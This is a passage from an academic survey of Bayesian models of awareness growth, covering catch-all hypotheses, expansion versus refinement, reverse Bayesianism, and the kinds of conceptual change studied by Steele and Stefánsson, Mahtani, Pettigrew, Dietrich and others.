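The usual defence of the third premise is that an agent has no principled way to decide how probable a catch-all is. De Canson traces this argument to the philosopher Wesley Salmon and reconstructs it as follows. First, catch-alls are unintelligible, since nobody can specify what they include. Second, if a proposition is unintelligible, we cannot tell how it relates to the evidence, so we cannot assign it a probability. Third, we should reject any theory that depends on such propositions.

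The trouble appears when the recipient gets evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she notices the parcel is thin, and thinks a novel would be this thin with probability 0.2 and a book of poems with probability 0.8. To condition on this, she also needs a probability for a thin parcel given the catch-all. If she says 0.1, the probability of "novel" falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. If she says 0.9, it falls to about 0.19. The ratio of novels to poems is 5 to 12 in both cases, which explains why some critics would keep the ratios between explicit hypotheses and give the catch-all no definite probability.

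De Canson's main reply is that we can know a lot about a proposition without being able to specify what it includes. If the recipient knows that her friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect something other than a novel or a book of poems. A physicist who has studied the long history of abandoned theories may reasonably doubt that the current ones are true, and so think it highly probable that the true theory is one nobody has yet formulated.

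She also doubts that anyone can say what makes a catch-all unintelligible. The recipient's inability to list every case cannot be the reason, because the recipient cannot list every novel either. The recipient could also recognise a case, since it is easy to tell that a book is neither a novel nor poetry. Someone with no training in physics may understand the names of two rival theories no better than "some other theory", although the two named theories are supposed to be the ordinary propositions. And many ordinary propositions are hard to assign a probability to, so Bayesians would have to give up much of what they study if they excluded propositions for that reason.

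These replies show that some catch-alls are easy to assess, but not that all of them are. In his master's thesis, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) argues that anyone who includes a catch-all should leave both its probability and the probability of the evidence given the catch-all indefinite. He also argues that the existing arguments for always including one fail. In practice, people do seem able to put numbers on a catch-all when asked, as the participants in the marble experiment did.

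### Whether an agent can grasp "everything else"

The marble experiment was an easy case in another way, because everyone knew that the whole was the marbles in the urn. Steele and Stefánsson worry about catch-alls that have no such limits, and their worry would remain even if assigning probabilities were easy. To understand "everything I have not listed", an agent needs some idea of the complete set of possibilities she is subtracting her list from. If she cannot articulate some of these possibilities, it is hard to see how she could have access to the complete set, and the idea of such a set may not be coherent.

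They do not take this as far as they could. They admit that propositions can be more or less abstract, and that an agent can have a probability for a proposition whose meaning she cannot state precisely. Their model also lets an agent have a catch-all if she thinks she may have left something out. But they reject building one into the model for every agent, so that an agent's space always coincides with the set of all possible worlds. If rationality does require catch-alls, they would rather see that argued for than built into the model.

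An analyst could instead add the catch-all on the agent's behalf and treat her as implicitly giving it a probability of zero. This would avoid the worry about what she can grasp. But if she may only divide that zero probability among the catch-all's parts, short stories also get zero, so the analyst would need another rule to raise their probability. Steele and Stefánsson reject this approach for a different reason. They want to describe the agent's own perspective, and they think tracking what a wiser observer can see only complicates the model.

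The hardest case for the refinement view is someone who is convinced that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems. She assigns no probability to "other", not even zero, because she has never considered it. De Canson replies that this person has mistaken a contingent proposition for a necessary one, and that orthodox Bayesians already have trouble with such mistakes, because their theory requires an agent to recognise every necessary truth and every logical relation between her propositions, which no real person does. De Canson thinks this person's unawareness is only another instance of this problem, known as the problem of logical omniscience.

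That seems a fair defence of orthodox Bayesianism, but it limits the scope of the refinement view, which then describes only agents who never mistake their list for a complete one. People often do make that mistake, like the participants in the urn experiment who left no room for a third prize. An account of how such people should revise their beliefs has to start from the list they actually had, so it has to treat the new prize as an expansion.

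### A second tenant and a second engraving

One discovery can also count as either kind when no catch-all is involved. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a visitor staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and gives a probability of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. As far as she is aware, Bob is the only tenant, so she also gives "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

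If her old possibilities were "the landlord" and "a tenant", she has divided "a tenant" in two, which is a refinement. If they were "the landlord" and "Bob", she has added a possibility incompatible with both, which is an expansion. She has had only one thought, so it would be artificial to split the episode into an expansion followed by a refinement.

Reverse Bayesianism fails here if it applies to all the propositions she started with. "Bob" and "a tenant" were equally probable, so they must remain equally probable, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. Restricting the rule to incompatible propositions gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" must stay equally probable, and since one of them must be true, each keeps its probability of 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equally probable, so Bob gets 0.5 and the other tenant gets zero.

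Steele and Stefánsson propose a narrower rule, which keeps the ratio of two propositions' probabilities fixed only if the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between them. Two propositions meet this condition if both are incompatible with what the agent has discovered. "The landlord" and "Bob" meet it, but "the landlord" and "a tenant" do not. The visitor can therefore move to 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant, which looks sensible.

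Mahtani then gives a second case with the same structure. Someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives a probability of 0.5 each to heads, tails and "lion". She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Under the narrower rule, heads and "lion" must stay equally likely, so any probability she gives to Stonehenge makes tails more likely than heads. But becoming aware of another engraving gives her no reason to think that a fair coin favours tails.

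| | Before | A sensible revision | What should stay equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singer** | landlord 0.5; a tenant (Bob) 0.5 | landlord 0.4; Bob 0.4; other tenant 0.2 | landlord and Bob |
| **Coin** | heads 0.5; tails (lion) 0.5 | heads 0.5; lion 0.4; Stonehenge 0.1 | heads and tails |

Because the two cases have the same form and call for different answers, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can rescue the rule.

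The coin also bears on whether a rational agent can violate Awareness Rigidity in an expansion, which Steele and Stefánsson left open. If the person's old list was "heads" and "tails with a lion", adding Stonehenge is an expansion, and the principle requires heads to have a probability of 0.5 given that the coin shows heads or a lion. In the sensible revision, this probability is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The coin is therefore a counterexample only under that description. If the old list was just "heads" and "tails", the change is a refinement and the principle holds.

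Mahtani's own explanation is that the standard description of the agent's earlier state is incomplete. Suppose the visitor discovers that the singer is in fact another tenant. If she is visiting for the first time and the flat looks like communal accommodation, she will be only mildly surprised. If she has often stayed there and Bob usually tells her everything, she will be astonished. The possibility had not occurred to her in either case, so conscious belief cannot explain the difference. Mahtani suggests that the visitor already had a dispositional attitude to the possibility, perhaps even a probability, that would show in how she bet or reacted. On this view, many supposed changes in awareness only bring existing attitudes to mind, although Mahtani does not extend the claim to radically new concepts.

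The argument from surprise is not decisive. The visitor might have had no attitude to a second tenant and worked out on the spot how surprising one was, using what she already believed about the flat and Bob. But this explanation also relies on more than the probabilities of the propositions she had listed, so it supports Mahtani's claim that those probabilities alone cannot settle the matter.

### Settling the possibilities first

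A natural response is to settle how the possibilities have changed before assigning them probabilities. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) separates awareness growth into these two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent settles which propositions she now distinguishes and which of them she identifies with her old ones. In the second, belief extension, she assigns probabilities to the revised set of propositions. Roussos reformulates reverse Bayesianism as a rule for the second stage that depends on the outcome of the first, and argues that it can then handle cases like Mahtani's.

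In the flat, for example, the visitor might match her old possibility "a tenant, that is, Bob" with the new possibility "Bob". If so, she has expanded her list and should keep Bob as probable as the landlord. In the coin case, she might match "tails, that is, a lion" with "tails". If so, she has refined her list, so tails keeps its probability of 0.5 and she only has to divide it between the engravings.

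This gives the right answers, but they now depend on which match is chosen. Roussos's model leaves that choice to the agent, and he proposes that she make it conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of her awareness that the discovery has not affected. The idea seems to suit both examples. The person with the coin divided her probability equally because a coin has two sides, and it still does. The visitor presumably did so because she thought two people lived in the flat, and she now doubts that. But the formal structure that the two cases share does not include those reasons, so someone has to supply them. Roussos spells out his proposal only for a special case and calls it partial.

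### What the standard arguments support

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, adapts six arguments for conditioning to the case of growing awareness. All six support conditioning when an agent learns new evidence, but the adapted versions disagree about how her beliefs should change when her awareness grows. There are three types of argument, each with a practical version, about the value of the agent's choices, and an epistemic version, about qualities such as the accuracy of her beliefs.

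| Type of argument | Refinement | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose the plan for revising beliefs with the highest expected value** | no constraint | no constraint |
| **Avoid plans that are sure to do worse than an alternative** | a weak constraint on plans | a weak constraint on plans |
| **Use the old probabilities to choose the new ones** | keep the old probabilities | no constraint |

The first type fails because the agent needs probabilities for the ways her awareness might grow to calculate a plan's expected value, and she cannot consider a specific way without becoming aware of it. The second type yields what Pettigrew calls the Weak Reflection Principle, which requires her present probabilities to be a weighted average of those she might adopt under her plan. This permits some strange plans. For example, she could give "Jan is on the left" a probability of 1/2, and plan to lower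 it to 5/12 if she discovers a distinction within the left and raise it to 7/12 if she discovers one within the right.

Only the third type of argument gives a firm result, and only for refinement. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then realises that there are two kinds of liberal. On the measures of accuracy that this argument uses, an agent expects her own probabilities to be more accurate than any others. She has no new evidence, so she still expects her old probabilities to be the most accurate and should keep "liberal" at 1/3. If she instead realises that Jan might be a leftist, which was not on her list, her old probabilities no longer cover every possibility, so she cannot use them to calculate the expected accuracy of a new set.

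So what the agent should do, according to the argument, depends on whether we call the change an expansion or a refinement. The argument also applies to more cases if de Canson is right. If the agent already had a probability for "Jan is something else", her old list was exhaustive, and the reasoning for keeping the probability of "liberal" at 1/3 would also apply to the discovery of leftists.

Pettigrew doubts that it is binding even for refinement. The agent might reasonably move to 1/4 for each of the four positions when she realises that there are two kinds of liberal, because she would have assigned those probabilities if she had known of all four from the start. Her probability for "liberal" would then rise to 1/2. His explanation is that her old probabilities guide her only while she sees the world through them, and that a new possibility can make her stand back from them and start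 again. Schipper's agent, who switches to another set of probabilities on becoming aware of something, is a formal example of the same idea. Pettigrew thinks the disruption is usually local, so discovering leftists would not affect her beliefs about the number of white rhinos.

### What the label depends on

Whether a discovery is an expansion or a refinement therefore depends partly on the agent's list. Discovering short stories refines a list that ends with "other" but expands one that does not. Discovering the second tenant refines "a tenant" but expands a list of named people. The label is not arbitrary, because agents differ in whether they have allowed for something they have not listed. But a rule that treats the two kinds differently can give different advice about the same idea, depending on the list.

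Both sides of the dispute still agree that the old propositions survive. De Canson defines a refinement as a change in which every proposition in the old algebra is also in the new one. Steele and Stefánsson think that an agent may come to understand her old propositions differently, but they still treat them as the same propositions. The conflict over Bob arises only because "Bob" and "a tenant" are both still available after the visitor thinks of someone else. A catch-all likewise makes room for short stories while leaving "novel" and "poems" as they were. It would not help with a reconceptualization, such as a reader deciding that "novel" had always been a confused category and sorting her books into categories that cut across it.

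## Reconceptualization: when the old possibilities do not survive

A reader who gives up the category "novel" can no longer ask how likely it is that her unopened present is a novel. Expansion and refinement do not have this effect, because they keep every old possibility in the new space, either whole or as the union of several finer ones. Describing every kind of change as a matching between new and old possibilities helps show what a reconceptualization removes.

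### One definition for every kind of change

W is the agent's old possibility space and W⁺ is her new one. We match each new possibility with the old one it falls under, if there is one. Her awareness has merely grown if this matching is a function f from all or part of W⁺ onto the whole of W, and an old possibility holds exactly when one of the new possibilities matched with it holds.

- In a pure expansion, f matches each old possibility with exactly one new one and leaves some new ones unmatched.
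- In a pure refinement, f covers the whole of W⁺ and matches at least one old possibility with two or more new ones.
- In a mixture, f leaves some new possibilities unmatched and also matches an old one with several, as when the tenant thinks of the sale and the interest rate together.

The function f also shows how the old probabilities should carry over to the new possibilities. In all three kinds of change, reverse Bayesianism applies to the groups of new possibilities that f matches with each old one.

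Most formal models of awareness have such a function built in. A possibility in Steele and Stefánsson's model is a list of truth values for basic propositions, so f only has to drop the propositions that the agent has just acquired. Dropping "Sold" from "Rent and sold" leaves the tenant renting at neither a higher rent nor the same or a lower one. That combination was not on her old list, so the possibility is unmatched. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives a logical model of how awareness grows. Every state after the change is a modified copy of an earlier state, and the copy of the actual state agrees with the original on the basic propositions they share. Even with this link, the model does not constrain the agent's new beliefs if she had given zero probability to becoming aware of the new propositions.

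A reconceptualization is a change for which no such function exists.

### What the function must preserve

The requirement that f preserve truth conditions is essential, because some function from W⁺ onto W exists whenever the new space has at least as many members as the old. For example, one could match the tenant's four possibilities with the four card suits. But if she stopped thinking about her apartment and thought only about suits, nobody would say that she had kept her old possibilities.

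This assumes that we can recognise the same proposition in two different spaces, and Mahtani points out that whether we can is itself a difficult question. If every change in awareness produced an entirely new set of propositions, no function would preserve truth conditions and every change would be a reconceptualization. Steele and Stefánsson seem to come close to this view when they describe all growth in awareness as replacing the old possibility space with an entirely new one, but in their model the propositions carry over.

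Sometimes more than one function meets the condition. This is why it is hard to say whether Mahtani's visitor, who thinks of a second tenant, undergoes an expansion or a refinement. On either reading, the change is not a reconceptualization.

If the agent's model also describes how its actions change the world, f could preserve that instead. If pressing a switch takes the new model from state s to state t, it should take the old model from f(s) to f(t). We can check this without judging what the states mean, which is useful when nobody can compare their meanings directly. But a wrong function can also pass this test. If the switch turns a lit lamp off and a dark lamp on, a function that swaps "lit" and "dark" passes, and an agent that wanted light and relied on that function would keep the lamp off.

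### Three ways for the match to fail

An agent can end up without a suitable function in three ways. The labels for them are introduced here and are not standard.

| | What goes wrong | What the old probabilities still determine |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion** | An old possibility has no new one to match it, because it turns out not to have been a possibility | At most, the ratios among the survivors |
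| **Repartition** | A new possibility takes in cases from more than one old one | A range for each new probability, which may be the whole range from 0 to 1 |
| **Replacement** | The old and new models have no exact finer description in common | Nothing exact |

One episode can involve more than one of these, just as a single thought can both expand and refine a list.

### Deletion

Steele and Stefánsson take an example of deletion from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A man who believes in homeopathy discovers that it has no more than a psychological effect, so he no longer counts it among the alternative physical treatments for his condition.

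Suppose he has been wondering why his cough cleared up. He gave a probability of 0.45 to the antibiotics, 0.25 to the homeopathic remedy and 0.30 to the cough having gone away by itself. He could now set the remedy's probability to zero, or he could remove it from the list. If he keeps the ratio between the other two explanations fixed, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 either way.

If he keeps the remedy at probability zero, he still has a view about it, and his algebra has eight propositions instead of four. If a new trial suggests that the remedies work after all, he already has a proposition that the trial bears on, although he cannot raise its probability by conditioning. If he has removed the remedy, he first has to expand his list.

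He also does not have to keep the ratio fixed. If he trusted the antibiotics only because the homeopath had recommended them too, he may now trust them less. The discovery would then change the ratio between the two remaining explanations, as the thought of a surprise party did in the case of the suspected affair.

Homeopathy is not the clearest example of a deletion, because a former believer still understands what it would be for the remedies to work. Discovering that they don't work looks like ordinary learning. The example fits Steele and Stefánsson's approach because they count as possibilities the ones an agent takes into account in a decision, and there is little reason to include a treatment with no effect in a decision table.

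The morning star and the evening star are a better example. An astronomer who thinks they are two bodies can list the possibility that a collision destroys one and spares the other. When she learns that both are Venus, she becomes confident that this will not happen, but it also seems that it was never possible.

Even this depends on what counts as a possibility. An orthodox Bayesian takes the whole space to stand for what is necessarily true, and de Canson distinguishes three senses of "necessarily true": true by logic, true in every way the world could really have been, and knowable without observation. The collision that destroys only one star is impossible in the second sense but not in the first or third, since the astronomer could not have learned by reasoning alone that the two stars were one. Because the orthodox space never changes, an orthodox Bayesian must either give the collision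 zero probability or say that the astronomer had been wrong about what was possible.

Steele and Stefánsson's definition of growth leaves no room for dropping a proposition. If X is the set of basic propositions that the agent is aware of, her awareness grows when X becomes

X⁺ = X ∪ Xⱼ

where Xⱼ is the set of new ones. A union contains everything that was in X, so no proposition can leave. They acknowledge the restriction and say that they adopt it for simplicity, in line with a tradition of modelling how people gain information and not how they forget it. They add that dropping a concept can be a rational response to a discovery, as in the homeopathy case, and leave the subject for future work.

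In Steele and Stefánsson's model, the union does not by itself stop an agent from losing a combination of propositions, because she also decides which combinations are consistent. The astronomer can keep "the morning star is destroyed" and "the evening star is destroyed" and still rule out the case in which only one is true. But they say they do not consider cases in which an agent deletes or retracts possibilities.

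### Forgetting and restricting

In *Changing Your Mind*, Bradley (2017) does allow awareness to shrink. Agents can extend their attitudes to a larger domain when they become aware of new prospects, his word for possibilities, and restrict those attitudes to a smaller domain when they forget some. In his view, the classical Bayesian models cannot fully handle either change, because agents in those models have an opinion about everything. He therefore builds quantitative models of the different kinds of change, drawing on a theory of belief revision by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their theory represents an agent's beliefs by a consistent set of sentences, which may leave a question open by containing neither a sentence nor its negation.

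How much a restriction disturbs an agent's beliefs depends on what she loses. Bradley's weather example, which Mahtani retells, combines four kinds of weather (cloudy, rainy, snowy and sunny) with hot and cold to give eight possibilities. If the agent stops distinguishing hot from cold, she can add up her probabilities in pairs, and her probability for rain stays the same. But if she forgets about snow, she has to scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

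*Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley, 2022) gives an example of the opposite case, in which awareness grows. A racegoer has carefully worked out how likely each of two horses, Speedy and Steady, is to win. At the last minute she hears that a third horse is running, about which she knows nothing. Bradley applies three principles: her new domain should include the third horse, her new probabilities should be consistent, and she should not revise anything that the news gives her no reason to revise. The third principle keeps the ratio of Speedy's probability of winning to Steady's fixed, unless the number of runners affects how the horses perform.

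The same principles seem to work for deletion. If the racegoer had believed that three horses were running and then found out that the third name on the card was a misprint, she should leave it out of her new domain, and she would have no reason to change the ratio between the other two. Removing the misprint improves her list, but forgetting a third horse that is running would leave her with the same two names even though that horse could still win.

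Deletion can also remove the object of a goal. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a system that has to locate the sister of someone who has no sister. Suppose that every possibility on the system's list puts the sister in some city. Deleting them all would leave nothing to assign probabilities to, so the system must also add the possibility that there is no sister. None of its old probability ratios survive, and its goal no longer has an object.

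Other goals survive and lose only the original reason for them. Pärnpuu also describes a devout Christian who loses her faith. She can still help the poor, because her new picture of the world also includes poor people, but she needs a reason that does not come from the Bible.

### Repartition

The reader with the unopened present loses much less of her world than the Christian does, but her old beliefs may be even less help to her. Suppose she thought the book was a novel with probability 0.6 and a collection of poems with probability 0.4. She then decides that the form of a book is a poor guide to what it is like, and that she should ask whether it tells a story. There are four underlying cases:

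1. a novel that tells a story
2. a novel that does not
3. poems that tell a story
4. poems that do not

Her old possibilities were {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and her new ones are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. This change is a repartition because she gives up the old distinction. If she kept the old distinction as well as the new one, she would have four possibilities, and the change would be a refinement.

Her old probabilities do not constrain the new ones. The probabilities of cases 1 and 2 must add up to 0.6, and those of cases 3 and 4 must add up to 0.4. Case 1 can therefore have any probability from 0 to 0.6, and case 3 any from 0 to 0.4. The probability of {1, 3} is the sum of the two, so it can be anything from 0 to 1.

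Her old utilities are not much more useful. Suppose she valued every novel at 10 and every collection of poems at 0. A book that tells a story is then worth the average of these two values, weighted by how likely it is to be a novel:

U({1, 3}) = 10 × P(1) / (P(1) + P(3))

| P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Probability of {1, 3} | Value of {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
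| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Every row is consistent with everything she used to believe and want. The value of {1, 3} can be anything from 0 to 10, and even these limits depend on her valuing all novels equally. If 10 was only an average, with some novels worth 30 to her and others −10, the value of {1, 3} could lie outside that range. Her old attitudes fix only the expected value of the present as a whole, which is 6 in every row. That doesn't help her if she has to choose between a book that tells a story and one that does not.

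She could settle the matter by dividing each old probability equally, as in the first row, but the result would then depend on how she counts the cases. If she recognised three sorts of novel, two of which tell a story, an equal division would give {1, 3} a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 0.5. She needs information about the four cases themselves, such as how many of the novels her friend buys have a plot.

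A repartition of this kind amounts to a refinement followed by a restriction. The reader first divides her two old possibilities into four, then merges the four into two new pairs, adding the probabilities within each pair. As in any refinement, reverse Bayesianism leaves open how the old probabilities divide, and her new probabilities depend entirely on that division.

Other repartitions preserve more. In general, the probability of a new group is at least the total probability of the old groups that lie wholly inside it, and at most the total probability of the old groups that overlap it. Suppose a naturalist counts whales as fish and gives an animal sighted at sea probability 0.6 of being a fish and 0.4 of being a mammal. If she reclassifies whales as mammals, every animal she used to call a mammal still is one, so the probability that the animal is a mammal must now be between 0.4 and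 1, and the probability that it is a fish must be between 0 and 0.6.

The mildest case is a merger, in which each new group consists of whole old groups, as when someone stops distinguishing hot from cold weather. The two limits then coincide, and the old probabilities fix the new ones exactly. A merger is the reverse of a refinement, so the agent loses detail. It still counts as a reconceptualization under the definition, because an old possibility such as "hot and rainy" is neither on the new list nor a union of possibilities on it.

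### Replacement

The naturalist's probabilities are limited because both of her classifications apply to the same animals. After a replacement, the old and new possibilities have no such set of cases in common.

A physician who has always explained illness by an imbalance of the four humours comes to accept modern medicine. "This patient has too much black bile" does not correspond exactly to any set of infections, deficiencies and tumours. If he simply deleted every humoral possibility and added the modern ones, he would have to throw away everything he had learned from his patients. He would do better to ask which modern diagnoses usually fitted the people he used to treat for black bile. This would give him a probabilistic translation between the two systems, which he could use to carry over some of his experience, though with some error.

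His patients also show why repartition is hard to distinguish from replacement. If a detailed enough description of their symptoms determined both the humoral diagnosis and the modern one, it would be a common refinement of the two, and the change would be a repartition. The same question arises for de Blanc's agent, which gives up atoms for a quantum theory.

### Typologies of conceptual change

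Philosophers of science have their own classifications of conceptual change, which rank changes by how drastic they are. Thagard (1990) argues that conceptual change is more than the revision of beliefs and comes in degrees, the most extreme being a fundamental reorganization of concepts. His illustration is the history of the concept of an acid. ISSS's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, an entry on a systems-science website, quotes part of a later list in which he ranks the kinds of change roughly by severity. Three of those it names are:

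- **Decomposition**, the discovery of new parts, as when physicists found molecules, atoms and subatomic particles.
- **Differentiation**, a distinction that makes two kinds out of one.
- **Coalescence**, a new, more general kind that links two things people had thought distinct.

None of these has to be a reconceptualization in the sense defined by f. Differentiation is a refinement, and so is decomposition as long as the old descriptions of the whole still hold in the same circumstances. Coalescence may not change the possibility space. Someone who distinguishes whales from dolphins already has the proposition "whale or dolphin" in her algebra, even if she has never heard the word "cetacean". She has reconceptualized only if she also stops distinguishing the two.

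Bozdag and De Benedetto's formal model represents eight of Thagard's nine degrees of conceptual change, the ones that alter the structure of a system of concepts. It leaves out the ninth, which Thagard calls tree switching, a sudden shift in how people interpret a system from the outside. In terms of f, the old and new concepts might match one to one after such a shift and stand in the same relations to each other, although the truth conditions had changed, so comparing only their structure would not reveal the change.

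A second approach classifies changes by how they affect the dimensions a theory uses to describe things. Zenker and Gärdenfors (2014), in *Communication, Rationality, and Conceptual Changes in Scientific Theories*, treat scientific frameworks as spatial structures instead of collections of sentences and distinguish five types of change. Scientists can add or delete a special law, change a dimension's scale or metric, change its importance, change whether dimensions are separable, or add or delete a dimension.

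Bradley's weather example shows how these types relate to the possibility space. Adding humidity as a dimension doubles the eight possibilities to sixteen, which is a refinement, while deleting temperature merges the original eight into four. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or deciding that temperature matters less, leaves the possibilities unchanged. Someone who accepts a new law that it never snows in hot weather could either give "hot and snowy" zero probability or delete it, a choice like the one facing the former believer in homeopathy. Adding another kind of weather, such as mist, is an expansion, though the number of dimensions stays the same.

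The most extreme change in this scheme is to exchange old dimensions for new ones. Zenker and Gärdenfors count the move from Newtonian to relativistic mechanics as a "deep conceptual change". The exchange is a repartition if the new dimensions regroup cases that the old ones covered, and a replacement if no finer description covers both.

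## Whether old and new descriptions always share a finer one

If some finer description always covered both the old terms and the new, there would be no replacements, and repartition might not need a theory of its own. The reader who gave up "novel" and "poems" could have made her change in two familiar steps, by crossing her old distinction with the new one and then merging the four cases into new pairs. The same steps work for any two ways of dividing one set of cases, because the overlaps between the groups always form a common refinement, which mathematicians call the join:

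W ∨ W⁺ = {w ∩ v : w is in W, v is in W⁺, and the two overlap}

On this argument, a theory of refinement and a rule for merging would together cover every repartition. But the formula requires both lists to divide up the same set of cases. Several formal models of awareness include such a set and show how useful it is.

### Grouping objective states

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice uses one fixed set of states and one fixed set of outcomes. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, lets both sets vary with the agent's context. His model also includes objective states and objective outcomes, which are the ones an omniscient observer would distinguish. Each of the agent's states is a group of objective states, and each of the agent's outcomes is a group of objective outcomes.

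An agent may overlook a possibility or think of it too coarsely. Someone choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may not consider tsunamis at all, or may treat "a tsunami" as a single possibility without asking which direction it would come from. The agent's awareness of outcomes can be limited in the same ways. He can therefore divide an outcome into finer ones, which Karni and Vierø's model does not allow, and he can also merge, drop or regroup outcomes.

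Dietrich's first diagram shows a change that does several of these things at once. It has four objective states, four objective outcomes, and an act that has one outcome in three of the states and a different outcome in the fourth. In an invented example, the states are four strains of an infection, s₁ to s₄, and the outcomes are full recovery, partial recovery, lasting illness and death. The act is taking a pill, which brings partial recovery from s₃ and full recovery from the other strains.

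| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **The patient's states** | common strains {s₁, s₂}; resistant strain {s₃} | common strains {s₁, s₂}; rare strains {s₃, s₄} |
| **The patient's outcomes** | full recovery; partial recovery or lasting illness | survival in any condition; death |
| **Taking the pill** | full recovery from a common strain, something less from the resistant one | survival in both states |

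At first the patient has not heard of s₄, and it has not occurred to him that he might die. Taking the pill looks like a gamble to him. After his awareness changes, the pill still works as it did before, but taking it now has the same outcome in every state he distinguishes, so decision theorists would call it a constant act.

Some regroupings would have left him unable to think about the pill at all. If he had kept his old outcomes but grouped s₁ with s₃, the pill would have brought full recovery from one strain in the group and only partial recovery from the other, so he could not have assigned it an outcome for that group. Dietrich's model makes no prediction about choices involving such acts, though Dietrich suggests that agents may tend to form the concepts they need to represent their options.

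### Three rules, and a change they do not reach

Dietrich has three rules for revising utilities and probabilities when the context changes:

- **R1:** U⁺(x) = aU(x) + b, with a > 0, for every outcome x on both lists.
- **R2:** P⁺(E) = kP(E), with k > 0, for every event E made up of states on both lists.
- **R3:** Enough objective events, such as the results of coin tosses, have a probability that does not depend on the context.

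R1 lets the agent change the zero and the unit of his utility scale, but not the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes he still recognises. R2 is a counterpart of reverse Bayesianism. R3 replaces a technical assumption in Savage's proof, which requires an agent who already distinguishes infinitely many states, so that he can divide the possibilities into arbitrarily improbable events. Dietrich's agent can distinguish only a few states, provided that he could always add coin tosses to them without changing his preferences. He need not have thought about ten heads in a row, but in any context where he does, he gives it a probability of (1/2)¹⁰.

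Dietrich proves that an agent's preferences satisfy six axioms adapted from Savage's exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every context and revises by these rules. If there is only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

Dietrich points out, however, that R1 and R2 are vacuous for the change in the diagram. No outcome is on both lists, and the only state on both is {s₁, s₂}. Any positive number is proportional to any other, so a patient who gave the common strains a probability of 0.9 may now give them 0.1. R3 does not help either, since it is about gambles like coin tosses, not infections. The model can represent the change, but it places no constraints on what the patient should believe or want afterwards.

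Using an intermediate list can limit the new probabilities more than changing the lists directly. The patient could first add s₄ and death to his lists, which is an expansion, and then merge. Suppose he gave the common strains 0.9 and the resistant strain 0.1, and now gives s₄ 0.1. By R2, the other two fall to 0.81 and 0.09. If he then merges s₃ and s₄ and adds their probabilities, the rare strains get 0.19. Whatever probability he gives s₄, the common strains cannot end up above 0.9, whereas R2 set no such limit on the direct change.

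But R2 does not require the agent to add the probabilities. In Dietrich's model, a merged state can be more or less probable than its parts taken together, and a merged outcome can have a higher utility than any of its parts, because the agent no longer has the parts in mind. In Dietrich's example, an agent who asks which of two countries would attack the other may find each attack unlikely, and hence war unlikely. If he thinks of war as a single scenario, he may find it likely.

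Dietrich also defines a "classical" agent, who gives an objective event the same probability however he describes it. Such an agent values each of his outcomes at the average utility of the objective outcomes in it, weighted by their probability:

U(x) = E(u | x)

This agent could merge the old and new descriptions by calculation alone, but Dietrich doubts that such an agent is realistic. If someone can take the objective states and outcomes into account when he evaluates his options, it is hard to see why he could not conceive of them.

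R1 and R2 are even less useful for the reader with the unopened present. None of her four crossed cases is on her old list or her new one, so the two rules are vacuous both when she divides her old possibilities and when she merges the results.

### Models with a joint vocabulary

Dietrich assumes one underlying set of objective states. Heifetz and colleagues use separate spaces, each with its own vocabulary, ordered by how much they can express. Functions called projections map each state in a richer space to the description of the same situation in a poorer one. Projecting in two stages gives the same result as projecting all at once.

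With three basic facts, p, q and r, there are eight vocabularies, from the empty one to the one that contains all three. Their eight state spaces contain 27 states in total. In nine of these r is true, in nine it is false, and in the other nine neither r nor its negation can be stated, because the vocabulary does not include r. An agent is unaware of r when r cannot be stated in any of the states he considers possible.

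Heifetz and colleagues require the spaces to form a complete lattice, so for any two spaces there is a least expressive space that can express everything in both. They need this to combine events, since "There will be a lawsuit or an innovation" makes sense only in a vocabulary that includes both lawsuits and innovations. They therefore assume that a joint vocabulary always exists. The assumption is natural if each state is a consistent description that is as full as its language allows, because pooling two vocabularies gives another vocabulary. *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* formally justifies this interpretation of states.

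Their example of a trade shows that the people in the model may be unable to use the joint vocabulary. The owner of a firm knows that it might face a lawsuit but has never thought of an innovation that would raise its value. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The true state is in a space that includes both, but neither of them can describe that space. If they were one person at two different times, she would have moved from a list about innovations to a list about lawsuits without ever using the common refinement of the two.

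Another common approach, from Fagin and Halpern (1988), uses awareness structures, which Schipper (2026), in *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, describes as ordinary models of possible states with an added function for awareness. All the states share a single language, and in each state the agent has an awareness set containing the sentences he is aware of. He explicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state he considers possible and is also in his awareness set. This approach can easily represent the reader's change of mind by removing "the present is a novel" from her awareness set and adding "the present tells a story". But both sentences belong to the language from the beginning, so this approach also assumes a joint vocabulary.

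### Awareness that only grows

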